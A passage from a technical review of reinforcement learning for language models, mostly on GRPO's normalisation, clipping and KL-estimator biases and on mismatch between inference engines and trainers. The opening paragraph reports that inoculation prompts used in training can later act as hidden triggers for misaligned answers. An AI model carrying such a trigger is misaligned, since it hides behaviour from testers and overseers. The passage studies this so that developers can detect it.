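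These results come from SFT, often on answers written by another model. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. RL also trains a model on its own outputs, usually with reasoning, so the problem may be smaller there. It may not disappear, though, and ordinary tests could miss what is left because a tester who doesn't know the training prompts is unlikely to guess the triggers. Developers who use inoculation should therefore record every inoculation prompt and, before release, test the model with each prompt, close variants of it, and its opposite.

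## How a widely used training algorithm distorts correct rewards

Most of the faults so far changed the feedback before the training algorithm used it. The algorithm itself, GRPO, can also distort accurate rewards when it turns them into updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less computing power. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It became popular after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it to train its reasoning models.

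Two papers from March 2025 proposed the best-known corrections. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed two divisions from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 30% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths competition, after training with plain GRPO. The team then added changes to the method one after another until the model reached 50%. Each gain therefore depends on the changes already in place, and the paper gives a single score for each step.

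### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose the tests for the median function are complete and the verifier runs the right code. The policy writes eight answers, and GRPO's advantage formula, with its division by the group's standard deviation, gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Sum of sizes | Sum without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
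| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

In a group of eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone right answer 2.65 times the advantage of each right answer in an evenly split group. A lone wrong answer on an easy task is scaled up in the same way. The evenly split group still has the largest total advantage, ignoring signs, but the division narrows its lead. The hard task's total is 44% of the evenly split task's without the division and 66% with it. *What Broke & Why* concludes that tasks the policy gets right half the time end up with the smallest advantages, which is true of the rarer result in each group but not of the group's total.

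*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what this does to the goal of training. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a task, the version without the division raises the average of $p$. With the division and large groups, training instead raises the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

On this scale, raising one task's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%, and so does raising one from 98% to 99%. A developer might want extra emphasis on hard tasks, but few would choose to put as much on tasks that the model has almost mastered.

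The correction is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. DeepSeek itself now does this, according to the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The measured effect on accuracy is small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on school maths problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. That gap is about as large as the difference between runs. At a much larger scale, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing all performed similarly.

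Some normalisation may still be worth keeping, because it stops the size of the updates from swinging with the rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting noisier gradients in exchange for less bias. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way of adapting the step size to each task. But in that paper's run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the different schemes gave the same results. The scaling factors for tasks with mixed scores differed by at most a factor of 1.5, so there was little weighting to correct. Leaving out tasks on which all the answers scored the same did make a visible difference.

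Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is a compromise, because it scales every task in the batch by the same factor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found this more robust than dividing by the group's standard deviation when the group's mean is subtracted first. But on easy data, when nearly every answer in a batch earned the same reward, the divisor became tiny and the updates too large, and training went better without the division. On hard data the choice hardly mattered.

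*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that removing the division doesn't make the advantage exact, because only groups with mixed rewards produce an update. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, a right answer should beat the average reward by 0.99. But any group of eight that contains a right answer has an average of at least 0.125, so the measured advantage is at most 0.875.

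### Dividing by the length

GRPO's second division happens when it spreads an answer's advantage over the answer's tokens:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The basic policy gradient has no such division. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every token should receive the full advantage. In the group with one right answer, each token instead gets:

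| Answer | Advantage | Per token at 200 tokens | Per token at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +0.0132 | +0.0013 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.0019 | −0.00019 |

Training therefore treats a 2,000-token wrong answer as though it were a tenth as bad as a 200-token one. Long wrong answers lose probability more slowly than short ones, so they make up a growing share of failures. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

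Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although it isn't in PPO's formula. The implementations had it before GRPO was published. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of fixed length. Dividing by the block length there only changes the scale, because the length is constant. In RL, answers vary in length, so the same division creates a preference based on length.

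Their correction divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They compared the two methods by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and led to much shorter wrong answers on the test questions, with similar accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but the change in length is what one would expect from removing the second.

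Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the algorithm may explain part of the steady increase in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer length during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. The algorithm probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO.

*DAPO* corrects the length bias differently, by summing the loss over all tokens and dividing by their total number, so that every token counts equally. This raised the score only from 41% to 42%, though the team found that answer length grew in a healthier way. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, it helped base models, which had only been pretrained, but models that had already been post-trained usually did better with the original division by each answer's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still divides by length in its published formula.

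### Answers cut off at the length limit

Training software stops any answer that reaches a maximum length. A cut-off answer usually contains no final result, so the verifier correctly fails it. But the update makes all the reasoning in the answer less likely, including reasoning that would have reached the right result a few hundred tokens later.

The simplest correction is to leave cut-off answers out of the update, as Chang and colleagues did for *Rufus-Air*. This was the first in DAPO's sequence of changes and raised the score from 30% to 36%. However, a policy that never stops writing is then no longer penalised for it. DAPO therefore also added a penalty that grows with length, from zero at 16,384 tokens or fewer to 0.5 at 18,432 and 1 at 20,480, where a right answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1. This raised the score from 38% to 41%. A correct answer can still receive less for being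 long, but the developers chose this preference and can see its size.

Whether leaving out cut-off answers helps depends on why they were cut off. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw a clear benefit with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which interrupted a lot of useful reasoning. The benefit was much smaller at 20,000 tokens, because many of the answers that reached that limit had become repetitive.

Khatri and colleagues avoid most of the problem by interrupting the model shortly before the limit. The software inserts a sentence beginning "Okay, time is up" and lets the model write a final answer, which the verifier can grade.

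### Clipping and rare tokens

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch (16 in DAPO's case). By the later updates, the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO inherits a safeguard from PPO, which compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of writing:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

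A token contributes nothing to the update if its advantage is positive and $\rho$ is already above $1+\varepsilon$, or if its advantage is negative and $\rho$ is already below $1-\varepsilon$. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

The limit is proportional to a token's probability, so rare tokens have less room to rise. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip takes effect, and even if it gained the full 20% from every batch, it would need 22 batches to pass 50%. A token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so the clip doesn't restrict its rise. A common phrasing can therefore take over quickly, while an unusual step that led to a right answer catches on slowly. DAPO reports that answers to the same question became nearly identical early in training and attributes this partly to the upper limit.

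The correction raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token would need 16 batches instead of 22. It leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. The score rose from 36% to 38%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a clip limit of 0.2 mainly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A limit of 0.28 mostly affected words like "is" and "the". The higher limit helped models that had already been through post-training, but it did little for base models and sometimes made them worse. This is hard to reconcile with DAPO, which started from a base model, though a larger one from an earlier generation.

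Some newer methods change how clipping works. CISPO keeps every token in the update and caps only each token's weight. GSPO applies the limit to the whole answer. In the first round of tests by Khatri and colleagues, both reached a substantially higher final accuracy than DAPO's clipping. But when the team put DAPO's clipping back into its finished recipe, the model reached a similar final accuracy and only learned less efficiently. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) lists seven such methods and calls them largely heuristic. Researchers have also used clipping to explain why random rewards can raise test scores, which a later section covers.

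### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

The last distortion affects the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to a reference model. The exact divergence is an average over everything the policy might write, so the software estimates it from the tokens the policy did write. With $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token, there are three common estimators:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = \ell + e^{-\ell} - 1.$$

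GRPO uses $k_3$, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls unbiased. The average of $k_3$ does equal the true divergence, but training uses the estimate's gradient. Changing the weights changes both the value of $\ell$ for each token and how often the policy picks that token. Software that differentiates the estimate for a fixed set of tokens captures only the first effect.

An example small enough to work by hand shows the size of the error. Suppose the policy can write only A or B, and the reference model writes A 90% of the time. The gradients below are with respect to the log-odds of A, and a negative number means that the penalty pushes A's probability up, towards the reference:

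| Estimator | Average value (policy writes A 50% of the time) | Average gradient (A at 50%) | Average gradient (A at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.511 | −0.549 | −0.067 |
| $k_1$ | 0.511 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.734 | −0.549 | −0.067 |
| $k_3$ | 0.511 | −0.400 | −0.890 |

The first estimator gives the right value for the divergence but does not restrain the policy at all. The second gives the wrong value but the right gradient. The third gives the gradient of the divergence with the policy and the reference swapped. Tang and Munos derived these results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) and found the mistake in widely used open-source projects. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same three results.

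When the policy is far from the reference, $k_3$ also becomes very noisy. In the last column, the policy writes A once in a hundred samples. That sample gives a gradient of −88, while each of the others gives about −0.01. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes unstable training and worse answers to such large updates.

The practical effect depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, where it stayed close to the reference, and found that $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes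 with $k_3$ and stable training with $k_2$ in experiments on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right.

DeepSeek's correction multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio $\rho$. Because $\rho$ depends on the weights, differentiating the product recovers the missing effect. In the example with A at 50%, the average gradient becomes the correct −0.549. DeepSeek doesn't report how much this helped. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, available in the training library verl, that reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$.

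Neither fix is complete. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that weighting by the ratio corrects the penalty for each token but not for the whole answer, because early tokens also influence later ones. A full correction exists, but it is very noisy for long texts. DAPO and Dr. GRPO avoid the problem by omitting the penalty, and DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none sometimes worked better for maths.

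### Why comparisons disagree

The studies differ in their starting models, the difficulty of their questions and their length limits, all of which affect how much distortion there is to correct. For example, a model that rarely hits the length limit gains little from better treatment of cut-off answers. DAPO's largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from a separate change, which kept replacing tasks whose answers all scored the same until every task in the batch had answers with different scores.

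Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. They fitted a curve to each run to separate the accuracy a method eventually reaches from the computing time it needs to get there. Most choices, including normalisation, mainly changed the computing time. The main exceptions in their early tests were the type of clipping and the numerical precision of the model's last layer, which matters because the generating and training software can compute different values. Comparisons like this one rank methods by accuracy, so a correction that mainly shortens wrong answers can look useless.

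### Testing the gradient and splitting the curves

A gradient test would reveal most of these distortions before training. A developer sets up a policy with two or three possible answers, calculates the exact gradient by hand, and compares it with the code's gradient, averaged over all the answers and weighted by their probabilities. Tang and Munos did this with 100 options. To test for the length bias, the developer only needs to give the same advantage to two wrong answers, one with 10 tokens and one with 100, and check that the code weights their tokens equally.

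The hand calculation has to start from the goal, such as maximizing average reward. If it starts from GRPO's published formula, the code will pass the check, because the formula itself contains the two divisions. The five PPO implementations would fail the check from either starting point.

The test can't show how much a bias matters in a real run, but developers can examine this by plotting length and reward separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are right and stay at 600 tokens, while the wrong ones grow from 800 to 1,600. The overall average rises from 700 to 1,100, which could be mistaken for deeper reasoning. Separate curves, which Liu, Chen and colleagues used to present their evidence, show that only the wrong answers got longer. The questions should stay the same throughout, since a model that has learned the easy ones will fail mainly on hard ones, which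 need longer answers anyway.

Splitting the reward in the same way shows whether a length penalty is lowering the reward for right answers. If they should earn 1 but average only 0.8, the penalty is discouraging correct work. Answers cut off at the length limit need a separate check, because the verifier counts them all as wrong. Letting a sample of them run past the limit and grading the results would show how many would have been right.

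## When the generating and training software disagree about the same model

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the policy being trained generated the answers used to train it. In a large RL run this is only approximately true, because one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*. It can bias the updates even when every reward is correct and the update rule has none of the faults described above.

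### Why there are two programs

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Once an answer is complete, a program can process all its tokens in parallel to compute an update. Generation is therefore the slow part, and *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of RL training time at roughly 70%. Developers generate answers with a fast *inference engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with a separate *trainer*, such as FSDP or Megatron.

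### Where the probabilities diverge

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, and rounds after each addition. If it starts with the 1, each addition rounds back down to 1, so the result is 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

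The engine and the trainer use different low-level routines, called kernels, which split up long sums in different ways. An engine may also change the order of its additions when it handles more requests at once. These differences can affect the generated text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a sentence written by Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the engine continued with "that", while the trainer, with identical weights, gave its highest probability (56%) to a colon and a line break.

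The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert, so a different part of the network processes the token. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found only small differences between the two programs in a model without experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, they found occasional very large differences as well as small ones. The very large differences were more common when the programs had picked different experts at more layers.

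Sampling settings can add a difference unrelated to rounding. With *top-p* sampling, the engine drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the remaining tokens have a combined probability of 95%, a token at 57% comes up 60% of the time, so an engine that reports 57% gives the trainer the wrong number. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends reporting the probabilities from which the engine drew.

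### How the difference biases an update

Let $\mu$ be the engine's version of the policy and $\pi$ the trainer's. For each token, the log-probability difference and the *importance ratio* are

$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = e^{\delta_t} = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the engine gives a token 52% and the trainer gives it 50%, $\delta_t$ is −0.039 and $w_t$ is 0.96.

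The trainer needs an average over answers drawn from $\pi$, but it gets answers drawn from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

Suppose the next word can be A or B, both are equally good, and both lead to answers with an advantage of +1. The trainer gives each word 50%. Choosing A pushes A's log-odds up by 0.5, and choosing B pushes them down by 0.5. If the trainer's own probabilities governed the choice, the pushes would cancel. If the engine picks A 52% of the time, the average push is

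$$0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02.$$

Training then makes A more likely only because the engine samples it more often. The new weights go back to the engine, and the next batch raises A's probability again. With an advantage of −1, training makes A less likely instead.

Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove this bias because, as Li and colleagues explain, advantages average to zero over whole answers but not at each point within them. When a partly written answer is likely to end up correct, the expected advantage is positive whichever of two equivalent words comes next.

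Multiplying each token's push by $w_t$ restores the balance in the example. A's pushes shrink to 0.50/0.52 of their original size and B's grow to 0.50/0.48 of theirs, so the average push returns to zero.

### From 0.0008 nats per token to 8 per answer

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured the gap for an unmodified vLLM engine running a model with 7 billion parameters in BF16. They averaged $\log\mu - \log\pi$ over the tokens that the engine wrote and got 0.0008 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities). The example with two words has the same gap:

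$$0.52\,\ln\frac{0.52}{0.50} + 0.48\,\ln\frac{0.48}{0.50} \approx 0.0008.$$

Readers wouldn't notice a word that appears 52% of the time instead of 50%. But differences in log-probability add up along an answer, and at this rate they average 0.0008 nats per token, or 8 nats over 10,000 tokens. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, a typical answer of that length is roughly 3,000 times as probable under the engine as under the trainer. The 8 nats is a net total, because the single-token differences have both signs and partly cancel.

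An exact correction would scale each answer's contribution by the product of its token ratios. Most long answers would then contribute almost nothing, while a rare few would dominate the batch. When Yu, Wang and colleagues added noise to the engine's weights, they estimated that even at the lowest noise level, it would take about $10^{27}$ answers corrected this way to provide as much information as one that needed no correction.

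However, a large total doesn't prove that training is going wrong. Li and colleagues ran an engine with 8-bit numbers and measured a total of 8.9 nats on long answers. Once they removed the push towards the words the engine was most likely to produce, the remaining bias was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient.

### Truncated importance sampling

Yao, Liu and colleagues described the problem in a post on 5 August 2025. Their experiments on Qwen2.5-32B showed that vLLM and FSDP give different enough results for the same model to turn *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, into *off-policy* training, in which it learns from another policy's outputs.

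Their correction, *truncated importance sampling*, multiplies each token's update by $\min(w_t, C)$. With $C = 2$, a ratio of 0.96 is unchanged and a ratio of 50 becomes 2. The cap introduces some bias but keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the update. A workshop paper by the same team, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports better results in ordinary BF16 training and stable training with heavily compressed engines.

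Token ratios correct for the choice of the next word but not for the words before it, so half-finished answers that the engine reaches more often than the trainer would remain overrepresented. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for the whole answer, and the training library verl adopted methods that discard answers whose ratios are too extreme. In a follow-up, Li and Liu (2025) distinguished bias, which sends the optimiser towards the wrong solution, from variance, which can stall it.

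Such corrections soon mattered for large models. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) called the mismatch a key cause of instability in RL and took steps to counter it when training a physics model with 235 billion parameters.

### Making the two programs agree

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing the number format instead. FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses 10 of them for precision, while BF16 uses 7. In FP16, the next number after 1 is about 1.00098, and both orders of addition in the earlier example give 1.0059. FP16 covers a much smaller range, so very small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor.

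In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They then selected 1,460 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should get close to 100% on such problems. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries:

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Result |
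|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the two divisions | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| The same with truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| The same, discarding answers with large ratios | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The untrained model scored about the same in both formats, so FP16 improved the training rather than the model's arithmetic. Another test supports rounding as the cause. When the team kept the trainer in BF16 and raised only the engine to 32 bits, the run became stable, but generation was nearly three times slower.

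FP16 has had mixed results. Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when they stored the trainer's weights in FP16, but not when they used BF16. On a small mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that FP16 gave the same average score on five maths benchmarks as no correction, 31.0. Greater precision makes the router less likely to pick different experts during training than during generation, but doesn't prevent it. Qi and colleagues did see gains with FP16 on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

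With *router replay*, the engine records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. *Batch-invariant kernels*, which Thinking Machines Lab described in 2025, add numbers in a fixed order however many requests the engine is handling. This makes the engine's output repeatable, but it removes the mismatch only if the trainer's calculations match too. Gu and colleagues report that exact agreement cuts speed by about half, although DeepSeek and others have since developed faster batch-invariant kernels.

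Some developers run the engine with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save time, even though this widens the gap. Gu and colleagues reduced the damage by having the trainer compute its probabilities at the same low precision. On maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base averaged 52.1 when both programs used BF16, 45.7 when only the engine used low precision, and 51.2 when the trainer matched it. The matched version trained 1.3 times as fast as the BF16 version.

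### A comparison with no mismatch

Corrections and number formats change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm the mismatch itself does. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* therefore introduces VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact shares the trainer's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels. The paper compares it with vLLM under REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch without clipping.

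On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since only the engine differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, at least in maths, the only subject tested.

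With GRPO, the team also compared two methods that existing software uses to get the old probability for the clipping rule. The trainer can recompute it, or the software can use the number the engine recorded. On Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities and vLLM, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it declined to about 0.4.

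Recomputing token probabilities in the trainer gives the trainer's probabilities for text that the engine generated. Using the probabilities recorded by the engine fixes this, but the update still improves the trainer's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine. In a short test on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one indicated by their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

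The disagreement also matters after training, because users get the generating engine's version of the model. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that developers should aim to improve that version directly. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) criticizes fixes that only align precision on the same grounds. The distinction between the two versions disappears if the programs agree exactly, and it matters most when a company serves a compressed model that the trainer can't reproduce.

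The VeXact runs also exposed a weakness in a common monitor, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, with the trainer computing both. In the run with recomputed probabilities, this number stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. A useful monitor has to compare the trainer's probabilities with the engine's.

### What causes the collapse

Qi and colleagues attribute the collapses to BF16 rounding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the number format fully explains them. In their own tests, changing the precision was not enough to prevent collapse. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, both the mismatch and the collapse appeared around step 300. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth suppressed the mismatch without changing the number format. They suspect that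 later updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects, but they leave this as an open question.

They also found that a surge in answer length gave early warning of instability. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Their theoretical upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. A schedule that cut the learning rate some time after this surge kept training stable. It also raised the best validation score, so the benefit didn't come merely from learning more slowly.

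Li and colleagues measured something that seems to contradict this. They split the mismatch into a part due to the engine's arithmetic and a part due to outdated weights:

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{\log\pi_{\text{new}} - \log\pi_{\text{old}}}_{\text{outdated weights}} + \underbrace{\log\pi_{\text{old}} - \log\mu}_{\text{arithmetic}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability under the weights that the engine used. For an engine that used 8-bit numbers, the part due to arithmetic stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training, while the part due to outdated weights grew.

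The length of the runs may explain the difference. Li's team trained for 40 steps and deliberately stopped the runs used for these measurements before any collapse, whereas Zhang's and Qi's teams saw the mismatch grow as their runs approached collapse. The VeXact result is also compatible with Zhang's account, since a mismatch may be necessary for collapse while the updates determine how large the mismatch becomes. One test would be to take a run that is about to collapse and switch it to an exact engine without changing the learning rate. Recovery would show that the mismatch was still driving the decline.

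The studies disagree about remedies too. Zhang and colleagues found that only truncated token ratios prevented collapse, but in Qi's tests runs using those ratios collapsed, while discarding whole answers worked. Combining the two corrections gave the closest match to VeXact. A correction that worked on one model may therefore fail on another, and a short trial may miss a problem that starts at step 280.

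### Which tokens and which methods need correction

Yu, Zhao and colleagues looked for the tokens that make correction difficult. They write the ratio as

$$w_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. A difference of 1 gives a ratio of 1.02 for a token at 99% and 2.5 for a token at 10%. A fixed cap of 2 therefore cuts the unlikely token, although the programs disagree equally about both.

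Their method caps the ratio at $1 + 2.3\,(1-p_t)$, which is 3.07 for the unlikely token and 1.02 for the likely one. It doesn't change small ratios, because ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. When the team also raised the smallest ratios, the small mixture-of-experts model's average score fell from 34.8 to 6.0.

On that model, training without correction scored 31.0, a fixed cap 31.4 and the new cap 34.8. On Qwen3-30B-A3B the figures were 68.3, 69.1 and 69.9. All three mixture-of-experts models in the study improved a little on average even without correction, so the mismatch lowered their accuracy but didn't make training collapse. The team trained only on school maths problems, which the largest model could already solve 95% of the time.

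Some training methods hardly need correction for this mismatch. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes the answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. The advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student learned just as well with a mismatch of 0.184 nats per token, over 200 times that of the standard engine, but failed at about 0.39 nats. With the same engines, REINFORCE failed at about 12 times the standard mismatch and GRPO at about 60 times.

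In the two-word example, the bias was the advantage multiplied by the gap between the programs. In distillation, the advantage shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher, and the bias shrinks with it. The bias doesn't shrink in this way in REINFORCE, because a right answer keeps earning its full reward. Neither of the corrections the team tried improved distillation, so developers who copy them from RL may add complexity without benefit.

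### Rollouts from outdated weights

An engine that waits for new weights after every update is idle much of the time. *Asynchronous* systems let it keep generating rollouts with the old weights while the trainer works, so some rollouts come from a policy several updates behind. For distillation, Yu, Wang and colleagues allowed a lag of up to eight versions. The mismatch rose only to 0.0028 nats per token, and training ran about 1.6 times as fast.

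Li and colleagues tested a much harsher case. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps without updating the engine, and compared this with a run whose engine was kept up to date but used 8-bit numbers. *Score centring*, a correction that Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, subtracts the average push that the engine's choices would produce at each position, which would remove the 0.02 in the earlier example.

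| Correction | Test accuracy, 8-bit engine | Test accuracy, outdated engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training on its own up-to-date outputs raised that to 46.5%. Centring was enough to handle the constant error of the 8-bit engine. With outdated weights, each biased update moves the trainer further from the engine and makes the next update more biased, and no correction fully made up for this feedback loop.

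The number of versions is a poor measure of risk, since eight small updates may change a model less than one large one. A better measure is the *effective sample size*, the share of the data that still counts after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[w]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

If half the tokens have an importance weight of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the normalized effective sample size is 0.8. On Qwen3-1.7B, this figure fell below 0.5 at step 11, the same step at which the run with importance sampling began to depart from on-policy training. Li's team therefore copies the current model weights to the generation engine whenever the figure drops below 0.5.

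Developers should record which version of the weights produced each token, because the generating engine can receive new weights in the middle of an answer. They can also compare a checksum of the engine's weights with the trainer's after each transfer. Otherwise, a transfer that fails without an error message looks like an ordinary delay that keeps getting longer.

### What to log for each token

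The basic check is to store the generation engine's log-probability for each token, recompute it in the trainer under the same weights, and compare the two. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, describes an option that logs the divergence and the effective sample size without changing the updates, so a team can find out whether it has a problem before choosing a correction.

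A small average difference can hide large differences on individual tokens. In one of the VeXact study's experiments, the average difference in each batch was small, but some tokens differed by nearly 1 nat, which is nearly a factor of 2.7 in probability. Plots should show the largest differences as well as the mean, and break both down by answer length and weight version.

Developers can also test an engine before training. Yu, Wang and colleagues had each candidate engine write a few answers, then rescored the same tokens with the standard engine. Testing six engines took 24 minutes on one graphics chip, compared with about six hours on eight chips for a single full training run. They correctly predicted whether each of eight distillation runs would succeed. But the mismatch during training reached 1.68 times the estimate, above their safety margin of 1.5, so the test doesn't replace logging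 it.

### Text that changes when the trainer reads it again

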